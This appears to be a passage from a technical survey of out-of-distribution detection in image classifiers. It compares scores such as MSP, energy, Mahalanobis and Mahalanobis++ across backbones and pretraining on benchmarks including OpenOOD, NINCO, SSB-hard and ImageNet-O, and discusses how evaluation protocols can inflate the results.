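Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) reported in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's accuracy on its known classes correlates strongly with its ability to detect new ones. The correlation held across training losses and architectures, on small benchmarks and on ImageNet. They then trained more accurate classifiers, used the maximum logit as the detection score, and matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks.

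Part of this correlation may come from how AUROC works. If the classifier labels a share *a* of known images correctly, then

AUROC = *a* · *A*₍correct₎ + (1 − *a*) · *A*₍wrong₎

where the two *A* terms are the AUROCs for correctly labelled and mislabelled known images. Yang and colleagues measured 86.9% and 54.7% for MSP. With an accuracy of 78%, these combine to 79.8%, their overall result. If accuracy rose to 88% and both terms stayed the same, the AUROC would rise to 83.0%. The detector would look better although it handled each kind of image exactly as before.

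The same breakdown explains the maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD. The maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP on correctly labelled images (86.3%) and better on mislabelled ones (61.8%), so it gained by accepting more known images that the classifier got wrong. This is the right behaviour if the aim is to find new classes, since a mislabelled microwave is still a known object, but it lets more wrong labels through.

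Wang, Vaze and Han later found that the correlation was positive on small datasets but negative on large ones. In OpenOOD v1.5, the more accurate transformers didn't detect novel classes noticeably better than a ResNet-50. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose between networks that differ in architecture or training.

### Gains that come from knowing the test set

Some detectors train on sample novel images, which creates another way to mistake something else for novelty. Wang, Vaze and Han found that training with Outlier Exposure's extra images raised the average AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6%, but mostly lowered performance in their large-scale tests. With maximum logit, the average AUROC over new-class sets fell from 84.1% to 80.8% when the extra images showed places, and to 71.1% when they came from a large general photo collection. The method worked better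 the more the extra images resembled the novel images in the test.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect for detectors fitted on top of a fixed network. The usual check is to fit a detector on half of a novel dataset and test it on the other half. The detector can't pass by memorising images, but it may have learned to recognise that dataset. In their stricter check, they fit the detector on all the other novel datasets and test it on the one left out. They call the difference in AUROC between the two checks the inflation.

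The experiments used the five OpenOOD v1.5 datasets with 11 ImageNet networks, and six datasets with six CIFAR-100 architectures. The starting point was VarRatio, a variant of the Mahalanobis score with nothing to tune.

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, dataset left out | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
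| One constant, chosen on the standard validation set | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Weights for 13 summary quantities | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for every feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

Fitting a weight for every feature appears to gain 9.8 points on ImageNet, but the gain is only 2.5 points when the test dataset is left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The gap is even larger at a working threshold, where the ImageNet detector's FPR@95 is 5% by the usual check and 35% with the dataset left out. The usual check inflated this detector's results most on SSB-hard, by 15.1 points, compared with 2.8 on OpenImage-O.

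To find the cause, Lee and Kang gave the detector an image's distances to all the known classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both lists contain the same numbers, but only the fixed order shows which class is close. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted list, and it was higher with the fixed order on all 17 networks. With the fixed order, a detector fitted on T-Rex pictures might learn that anything near "triceratops" is novel, which would work on more T-Rex pictures but fail on fur seals.

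They also derive a formula for linear detectors. Let Δ be the shift from the average known image to the average image of a novel dataset, measured relative to how features vary, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other datasets. The usual check gives a separation of ‖Δ‖, and leaving the dataset out gives ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the inflation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

For a shift of length 2, the usual check gives an AUROC of about 92%. Leaving the dataset out lowers this to about 90% when cos θ = 0.9, which is close to the average for inputs that hide class identity, and to about 71% when cos θ = 0.4, which is close to the average for inputs that reveal it. The predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 274 combinations of network and input.

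The stricter check can be too pessimistic, because it had only four or five datasets to fit on and inflation was still falling as more were added. The experiments also covered only linear detectors and small networks. Choosing a single constant on the standard validation set caused no inflation. This suggests that results for scores like kNN and ReAct, which OpenOOD v1.5 tuned this way, are not inflated either, though the constant tested belonged to a different score. The original Mahalanobis method is more at risk of inflation, because it fitted a separate set of layer weights for each novel dataset.

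### Why rankings change with the known classes

Even a detector fitted without novel images may do well only with certain known classes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text. These models can classify images without further training by comparing an image's features with those of each class name, using the cosine similarities as logits. With CLIP, they compared seven scores on 17 sets of known classes. Some of the FPR@95 values, where lower is better, are shown below.

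| Known classes | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75 | 97 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 21 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 22 | 98 | 0 | 38 |

MCM is MSP with the softmax adjusted for cosine similarities. NegLabel adds thousands of WordNet words that don't describe the known classes and checks whether the image matches those instead. Each of the seven scores exceeded 80% on at least one set of known classes.

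De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing level from sharpness. Level is the highest similarity to any class name, and sharpness is the gap between that similarity and the average. MCM, like MSP, depends only on the gaps between logits, so it reflects sharpness but not level. Maximum logit measures only level. Energy here mostly follows the average similarity, because the similarities are too close together for the largest to dominate the sum.

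MCM does fairly well on ImageNet because known photographs usually match one of the 1,000 class names clearly, which makes sharpness informative. Sharpness is much less informative for satellite images, which match none of their class names clearly. NegLabel's performance depends on whether its extra words cover the novel images. It improved on MCM by 13 points on ImageNet but was worse by 7 on CIFAR-100 and by 38 on handwritten digits. NegLabel's extra words and the names of novel ImageNet-21K classes both come from WordNet, so the extra words may include some of those names, which would favor NegLabel on ImageNet.

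Many of these tests change class and image style together. For birds, satellite images and most other specialised sets, the novel images were the general photographs used with ImageNet, and the team didn't remove overlapping classes. Mahalanobis's 0% on satellite images may only mean that it separates satellite images from ordinary photographs. SSB-hard and NINCO are also still labelled "near" in these tests, although they don't resemble satellite images. The ImageNet and CIFAR rows avoid this problem because they use their own benchmark sets. The ranking also reverses there, with Mahalanobis 35 points worse than MCM on ImageNet-1K and 44 points better on CIFAR-100.

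The team's remedy accepts an image only if its original score, level and sharpness are all typical of known images. This lowered MCM's average FPR@95 over five benchmarks, with related datasets grouped, from 42.6% to 30.5%. The improvement was smaller on near classes. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, FPR@95 fell from 88.7% to 85.5% on SSB-hard and from 79.9% to 72.0% on NINCO. With SigLIP2, another vision-language model, the remedy raised FPR@95 on both datasets. An image of an unseen class still passes if its score, level and sharpness are typical, and near classes are the most likely to produce such images.

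### When a new style should trigger a rejection

Detecting a change in image style can be useful. Wang, Vaze and Han give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. At night, cars are still a known class, but the system may recognise them less reliably, so a warning would help. An operator who wants to know when conditions have changed could reasonably prefer energy to MSP.

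The case is weaker if the operator only wants to catch wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a score separates correctly labelled images from all others, including images of new classes. With renditions as the known images, MSP had an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 67.1% for ViM, 66.4% for energy and 52.7% for kNN. The newer scores were affected by style even when the classifier labelled the images correctly. Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar but much smaller difference using a measure that counts accepted images with correct labels and rejected images with wrong labels. Averaged over thresholds, it was 0.661 for MSP and 0.655 for energy.

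The source of the images therefore matters when interpreting results on near classes. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, like the training images, while many of NINCO's images come from elsewhere. Sensitivity to style could explain why kNN trailed MSP on SSB-hard but not on NINCO in OpenOOD v1.5, and kNN's 20-point deficit on ImageNet-OOD is consistent with this explanation. The datasets also contain different classes, so these results don't prove it. One test would be to collect new photographs of the SSB-hard classes from NINCO's sources and see whether kNN catches up.

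## Gains from large pretrained vision models

The plain Mahalanobis score was close to chance on near classes with the standard ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5. The same score is one of the best for near classes on some networks that were pretrained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned on the known classes. Both pretraining and fine-tuning affect which score works.

### The 2021 results on CIFAR

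Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT), pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution test set. The feature-based Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 95.5%, against about 85% for the best earlier method. MSP reached 91.9% on the same network, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require a feature-based score.

The ViT was compared with several other pretrained networks, including MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers, and a ViT pretrained without labels using DINO.

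| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| BiT, larger | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| ViT | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| ViT pretrained with DINO | 89.0 | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Accuracy on the known classes doesn't explain the ViT's higher AUROC. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate, but its AUROC was 5 points lower with Mahalanobis and 8 points lower with MSP. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, did almost as well as the ViT, so attention isn't essential. Fort and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps the ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include the same networks without pretraining, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

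Within a single network, accuracy and detection did rise together. Stopping the ViT's fine-tuning early lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points and its AUROC with Mahalanobis by 2.5 points. The early-stopped ViT can also be compared fairly with the DINO network, since both classified about 89% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The ViT, which was pretrained with labels, had an AUROC 4 points higher with Mahalanobis and almost 8 points higher with MSP.

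Labels are a plausible reason for that lead, although the two networks were also trained differently. Fort and colleagues describe both as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but DINO's developers mostly used the smaller ImageNet-1K. If the DINO network was one of theirs, it was also trained on fewer images.

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) first pretrains a ViT on another label-free task, filling in hidden parts of an image. It then fine-tunes the ViT on ImageNet-21K and finally on the known classes. Mahalanobis again did better than MSP and energy, but because the fine-tuning used ImageNet-21K labels, the result doesn't show that a detector can do without them.

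Fort and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the linear-classifier test proposed earlier for fur seals. They froze a network that combines a ResNet with a ViT, trained a linear classifier on its features using labelled CIFAR-10 images, and tested it on new ones. With 100 images per novel class, the AUROC was 99.7%, against 96.2% for Mahalanobis on the same network. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the linear classifier reached 97.7%.

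Fine-tuning on the known classes therefore made the difference between the two datasets easier to find. Part of that difference may reflect which dataset an image came from rather than its class, a problem Lee and Kang found with detectors fitted on novel images. The Mahalanobis score missed some of this difference because it has to set its directions without using any novel images.

### The NINCO test set

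CIFAR images are tiny, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO, their hand-checked test set, to study pretraining on full-size photographs. They took 35 of its 64 classes from a collection of iNaturalist species photographs, 7 from a food collection and the rest from other datasets and the web. They chose classes for variety and difficulty, so NINCO isn't a random sample of the images a classifier might be given.

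For each class, they used dictionaries, species descriptions and Wikipedia to decide whether any ImageNet-1K label could cover it. For example, they ruled that the northern elephant seal isn't a sea lion, partly because sea lions have visible ears. They dropped images in which a known object was even partly visible, images they couldn't decide on, and images without the novel object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

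The people checking the images saw a ViT's five most likely labels next to each one, to help them remember the 1,000 classes. This may have given ViTs a slight advantage, because known objects that a ViT recognises were easier to notice and remove.

Cleaning also increased Mahalanobis's measured lead over MSP on a ViT. In samples from four popular test sets, removing the images with known objects lowered the FPR@95 of both scores, but it lowered Mahalanobis's more.

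### Scores and backbones on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers. The table gives mean AUROCs over the 64 classes for some of these classifiers. ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and SwinV2 and DeiT3 are vision transformers. JFT is a private collection of about 300 million images.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | kNN |
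|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 87.2 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.9 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21K | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| BiT | none | 78.0 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 77.9 | 68.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
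| SwinV2-B | none | 84.6 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.7 | 81.1 | 74.9 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.6 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT | 86.8 | 83.6 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 79.2 |

MSP improves roughly in line with accuracy, so pretrained classifiers, which are usually more accurate, usually do better with it. But when each classifier was paired with its best score, the 12 trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted between 54% and 64% of novel images at the usual threshold, with accuracies from 78% to 85%. The pretrained BiT accepted 41% with ViM, although its accuracy of 82% is within that range.

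Pretraining BiT on ImageNet-21K improved MSP by 2 points and Mahalanobis by 19, so it helps feature-based scores in ways beyond raising accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in this advantage between novel classes that have a counterpart in ImageNet-21K and those that don't.

Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT-B was the best detector, with an FPR@95 of 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same network. It was much less dependable on other networks, and accepted more novel images than MSP on 11 of the 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis did so on only 4, and had a higher AUROC than MSP on all 26. It would be the safer choice for someone who has to pick a score before testing it on their network.

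The nearest-neighbour score worked poorly with the best ViT, accepting 62.7% of novel images, almost 11 points more than MSP. Rescaling the features to length 1 can't fully explain this, because class-mean cosine also ignores length and accepted only 46.0%. Setting *k* = 1,000 may also contribute, since a known image's thousandth neighbour is near the far edge of its class or outside it.

High accuracy didn't guarantee good features for detection. DeiT3-B was more accurate than the ViT-B, but its FPR@95 with relative Mahalanobis was 48.8%, against 31.2% for the ViT-B. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe DeiT3-B's training as distillation-based, meaning that the model learns from another network's outputs. The ViT pretrained with CLIP had an FPR@95 of 50.5%, and training it on about 12,000 ImageNet-21K classes between CLIP pretraining and fine-tuning lowered this only to 47.3%. The EfficientNet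 pretrained on JFT was worse still, at 68.7%.

Without fine-tuning, CLIP did poorly when given only the names of the known classes. The better of two versions wrongly accepted at least 67% of NINCO images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones, CLIP's AUROC was 69.5%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 94.7% by also supplying the names of the ten novel classes, but most operators wouldn't know those names in advance.

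### Why pretraining might rescue Mahalanobis

One explanation is that pretraining adds useful distinctions to the features. A network trained to label 21,000 classes has to learn many differences that labeling 1,000 classes doesn't require, and some may survive fine-tuning. The features for an image of a T-Rex could then differ from those for a triceratops, even though only triceratops is among the 1,000 classes.

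Pretraining may also help by changing the shape of the feature clusters. If it brings them closer to the Gaussian shape and shared covariance that the Mahalanobis score assumes, detection can improve even when the features contain no new information.

The SwinV2-B results don't fit a simple version of either explanation. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised its MSP result by 6 points but its Mahalanobis result by only 2. Müller and Hein compared a pretrained SwinV2-B with a pretrained ViT-B in their work on Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length. The SwinV2-B was more accurate, at 87.1% against 84.5%, but plain Mahalanobis accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as in-distribution with the SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT-B.

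Dividing each feature vector by its length also brought the SwinV2-B down to 31.3%. The network and its training were unchanged, so its features already contained the information needed to reject those extra images, but variation in length had hidden it. Doubling the length of every NINCO feature vector made plain Mahalanobis reject all of the novel images.

Rescaling also spread the false alarms more evenly across the known classes. At the usual threshold, a detector rejects 5% of the 50,000 validation images, or 2,500. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 known classes with plain Mahalanobis and from 728 with Mahalanobis++. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, they would come from about 920. The shared covariance therefore fits better after rescaling, but the detector still rejects images from some classes disproportionately often.

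### Mahalanobis++ by backbone

Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet-1K classifiers. The table gives FPR@95 on NINCO for some of them (lower is better). "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines image augmentation with regularisation, and EVA02-L is a large vision transformer.

| Backbone | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
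| ConvNeXtV2-L | ImageNet-21K | 38.7 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | none | 63.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 42.1 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 48.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 48.2 | 34.4 |
| SwinV2-B | none | 69.5 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21K | 61.0 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 38.3 |
| DeiT3-B | none | 66.7 | 63.7 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 53.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then 12,000 classes | 49.7 | 57.2 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.9 |
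| ViT-B, augreg | ImageNet-21K | 56.8 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| EVA02-L | ImageNet-21K and other images | 29.0 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| *Average of all 44* | | 58.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

Rescaling removed most of the difference between plain and relative Mahalanobis, leaving their averages within half a point of each other. Over all five OpenOOD test sets, rescaling improved plain Mahalanobis on 41 of the 44 classifiers.

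Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs, the backbones on which plain Mahalanobis had looked strong. Their feature lengths already varied little, so there was little for rescaling to correct, and it made detection on NINCO 4 to 5 points worse.

Evening out feature lengths doesn't fully explain the benefit of pretraining. In the table, even with the rescaling in Mahalanobis++, the pretrained versions of ConvNeXtV2-L, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B accepted 18 to 25 percentage points fewer novel images than the versions trained only on ImageNet-1K. The distinctions learned in pretraining are a likely reason, but rescaling corrects only length, and pretraining could improve the shape of the clusters in other ways.

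The gains are less convincing on SSB-hard, whose classes are close in meaning to the training classes. With the pretrained SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted 62.0% of SSB-hard images, compared with 81.4% for plain Mahalanobis, but MSP accepted 63.8% and energy only 47.8%. With the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ and energy were within one percentage point of each other.

However, SSB-hard can't show which score is better, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the training classes in 41.6% of the images they checked. A perfect detector that accepted those images at the usual 95% rate would have an FPR@95 of about 40%.

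### How much rescaling is right?

Rescaling doesn't have to be all or nothing. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide the features by a power of their length:

**z** = **h** / ‖**h**‖^β

Setting β = 0 gives plain Mahalanobis, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, feature vectors of lengths 10 and 40 are rescaled to lengths 3.2 and 6.3, which keeps some of the original difference. A negative β increases the difference.

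The best value of β varied widely between backbones and test sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues therefore choose β for each backbone without using novel images. From the known features, they measure the number of directions in which images spread out locally and how steeply the variance inside classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. They multiply the two and choose the β at which the product has its clearest turning point.

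Averaged over 12 fine-tuned transformers and the five OpenOOD test sets, the FPR@95 was 52.7% for MSP, 37.2% for plain Mahalanobis, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% with the chosen β. Full rescaling, as in Mahalanobis++, therefore lowered the average by 1.2 points, much less than the 7.6 points Müller and Hein found on their 44 classifiers, so its benefit depends heavily on which networks a study includes. The two studies' results agree for the ViTs pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K. In the newer study, full rescaling raised the FPR@95 from 35.7% to 38.7% on the base-size ViT and from 25.3% to 28.2% on the large one.

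The product is more useful as a practical guide than as an explanation. Across backbones, a lower product was associated with better detection, but within a backbone, the selection rule often picks the β where the product is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across backbones need not identify the best setting for a particular backbone.

### Fine-tuning can undo the benefit

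Two of Müller and Hein's ViTs started from the same checkpoint, pretrained on ImageNet-21K with augreg. The developers fine-tuned them with different learning rates (the size of each training step) and different image augmentation. Plain Mahalanobis accepted 31.3% of NINCO images on the first network and 69.8% on the second, even though the second was slightly more accurate. Rescaling lowered the second figure to 45.9%. Pretraining data can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both networks.

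Müller and Hein (2024) had already examined such effects in 296 fine-tuned ViTs in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*. Of these, 222 came from one family, were pretrained on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, and varied systematically in their training settings. The other 74 started from CLIP. This design is closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of unrelated public models would be.

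Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the strongest detectors, and the best of them accepted less than 30% of NINCO images as in-distribution when scored with Mahalanobis distance. Some ImageNet-21K networks accepted only about 40% even before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. No CLIP network or network trained only on ImageNet-1K in the study did that well with any score. These results suggest that ImageNet-21K pretraining itself supplies useful distinctions. Fine-tuning improved plain Mahalanobis detection on every ImageNet-21K network tested.

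Relative Mahalanobis may depend less on fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues found that it helped most on networks without fine-tuning, and that some of these networks matched or beat their fine-tuned versions. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier suggestion that fine-tuning removes irrelevant variation, since relative Mahalanobis already cancels much of that variation.

### Accepting a black image

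A detector that does well on difficult photographs can still fail on simple synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of 400 such images, including plain colors, stripes and several kinds of noise. They counted a set as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of its images. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed more than one set on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while class-mean cosine did so on 7.

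On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP and cosine rejected them all. Mahalanobis passed every synthetic test on the pretrained ViT-B, one of the few backbones where it did so, but ViM still accepted all the white images. These errors could also occur in practice, since a covered lens or a failed camera could easily produce a plain black image.

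In the 2024 study, the performance of the Mahalanobis score depended heavily on the fine-tuning learning rate. For most ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, its FPR@95 on the synthetic images was close to 0% at a rate of 0.01. At 0.03 it was never below 30%, and some of the networks that failed were among the most accurate in the study. An operator could not have foreseen these failures from a network's accuracy or from a good result on NINCO.

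Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis without rescaling failed 5 of the 17 synthetic tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP. Mahalanobis++, which rescales the feature vectors, failed none on any of the three models. Many of the failures occurred because plain images produce short feature vectors, which rescaling lengthens, but photographs of novel objects often produce longer feature vectors than known images do.

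### What public models can't separate

Most of these comparisons use existing networks trained for other purposes, so the networks differ in several ways at once. ImageNet-21K has more images than ImageNet-1K, but also about 20,000 more classes, some of which appear among the novel test classes. CLIP differs from ImageNet-21K pretraining in its images, its training loss and its use of captions instead of class labels. Even networks with the same architecture and pretraining data can differ in augmentation, learning rate and image resolution.

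The training recipe can have a large effect. DeiT3-B and ViT-B are both base-size transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but when Bitterwolf and colleagues ran them at the same image resolution, plain Mahalanobis accepted 53.9% of NINCO images with DeiT3-B and 27.5% with ViT-B. The benefit of ImageNet-21K would therefore look modest in a comparison that included only DeiT3 and very large in one that included only the augreg ViT. Comparing the 222 related ViTs avoids much of this problem, but it still can't separate the effect of more images from that of more labels.

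One could separate the effects of label detail and the number of images by pretraining the same ViT several times. Three runs would use the same ImageNet-21K images, one with all the labels, one with only broad categories and one with no labels. Fine-tuning each version on ImageNet-1K, with the same settings and the same set of learning rates, would show how much the detailed labels contribute. A fourth run on a random tenth of the images, with all the classes kept, would show how much depends on the number of images.

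## ImageNet-O measured again with modern models

The near-chance results on ImageNet-O came from MSP, mostly on networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer backbones and 21 scores. Their best detector wrongly accepts 18% of the ImageNet-O images at the usual threshold and has an AUROC of 95.8%. Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement, but most of these networks were trained on a collection that contains the ImageNet-O images.

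### Results by backbone

| Backbone | Type | Pretraining before ImageNet-1K | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| SwinV2-B | transformer | ImageNet-21K | 38.4 | 91.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | ImageNet-21K | 32.8 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-21K | 31.9 | 93.6 |
| DINOv3-7B | transformer | 1.7 billion images, no labels | 30.6 | 92.6 |
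| DINOv2-g | transformer | 142 million images, no labels | 30.6 | 93.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | convolutional | no labels, then ImageNet-21K | 22.7 | 94.7 |
| EVA02-L | transformer | no labels, then ImageNet-21K | 18.0 | 95.8 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 scores separately for each backbone and measure, so the two figures in a row may come from different scores. For EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ was best on both measures. The researchers left the two DINO networks unchanged and only trained a linear classifier on the networks' features.

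The transformer architecture can't explain the gain by itself, because ConvNeXtV2-L is convolutional and has a lower FPR@95 than four of the five transformers. SwinV2-B, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 are more closely matched, with about the same number of parameters (87 to 89 million), almost the same accuracy and the same pretraining collection. The FPR@95 of ConvNeXt-B, the convolutional network, is between those of the two transformers, and its 0.9-point gap to the ViT could be due to chance because there are only 2,000 novel images.

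Size doesn't explain the ranking either. The two best networks are larger than these three, but DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, does about as well as the ViT with 87 million.

### Why the old figures aren't a baseline

The best MSP result among the original 25 networks was an AUPR of 24.8%. The new 95.8% is an AUROC, so the two numbers aren't comparable. A new AUPR wouldn't be comparable either, because random guessing would score about 4% with the 48,365 known images that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, compared with 16.7% in the original test.

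The list of known classes also grew from 200 to 1,000. A longer list gives a novel image more classes to resemble, but it also spreads the probability over more candidates, so it isn't obvious whether MSP should do better or worse.

The new figures are also higher because they come from whichever score did best on the test images, and an operator couldn't choose a score that way. The size of the increase depends on the backbone. Wang and colleagues compared nine scores on BiT, and the best AUROC on ImageNet-O was 14.4 points above the average of the nine. On OpenImage-O, the gap was only 5.6 points. On the ViT they tested, the best AUROC on ImageNet-O was about 4 points above the average, so a poor choice of score would have lowered AUROC much less.

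### Scores on BiT and ViT

Wang and colleagues' results are a better baseline because they report AUROC and treat all 1,000 classes as known. These are their ImageNet-O figures for eight of the nine scores. (The ninth, ODIN, matched the maximum logit almost exactly.)

| Score | BiT, AUROC | BiT, FPR@95 | ViT, AUROC | ViT, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1 | 96.9 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| Maximum logit | 63.0 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 44.2 |
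| Energy | 63.6 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 41.3 |
| KL matching | 65.7 | 86.7 | 84.1 | 55.7 |
| ReAct | 67.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 42.6 |
| Residual | 81.6 | 65.5 | 88.2 | 47.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.4 | 70.1 | 92.8 | 37.0 |
| ViM | 83.9 | 61.5 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

KL matching compares an image's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each known class. Residual is ViM without the energy term.

Replacing MSP with ViM on BiT raises the AUROC from 57.1% to 83.9%. Keeping MSP and switching to the ViT raises it nearly as much, to 81.9%. Making both changes raises it to 92.6%, a gain far smaller than the sum of the two separate gains, so a better backbone fixes many of the errors that a better score would have fixed.

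The gap between logit-based and feature-based scores is also smaller on the ViT than on BiT. Mahalanobis is ahead of energy by 17 points on BiT but by only 2 on the ViT. Residual is 18 points ahead of energy on BiT and 2 points behind it on the ViT.

One likely reason is that ImageNet-O's selection of images that fooled the ResNet-50 hurts logit-based scores less on the ViT than on BiT. On BiT, MSP's AUROC is 27 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, and energy's is 21 points lower. On the ViT, the drops are 11 and 7 points. Residual doesn't use the logits, and its AUROC on BiT is about the same on ImageNet-O (81.6%) as on OpenImage-O (80.6%).

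Wang and colleagues also tried to fix MSP on BiT by adding up the probabilities of related classes and taking the largest total, so that two similar known classes no longer lower each other's scores. This raised the AUROC to 63.9%, about the same as with energy and still well below the AUROCs of scores that use the features directly.

### Separating pretraining from architecture

Wang and colleagues' BiT was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while their ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the models differ in both architecture and pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives the FPR@95 on a random sample of ImageNet-O, from which Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images that were unclear or showed a known class. About 300 images remain, so each figure has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

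| Backbone | ImageNet-21K pretraining | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | no | 81.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| ViT-B | yes | 58.3 | 38.5 | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| BiT | no | 96.8 | 97.7 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| BiT | yes | 82.2 | 79.0 | 33.3 | 39.5 |
| SwinV2-B | no | 84.1 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 59.9 | 40.1 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 91.3 | 96.1 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
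| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 58.3 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 43.4 |

Without extra pretraining, the ViT accepts at least 77% of the novel images with any of these four scores, and BiT does better with Mahalanobis or kNN. With extra pretraining, each architecture accepts between 29% and 43% with the best of the four scores. That is 30 to 48 percentage points lower than the same architecture without it, and the convolutional networks improve as well as the ViT.

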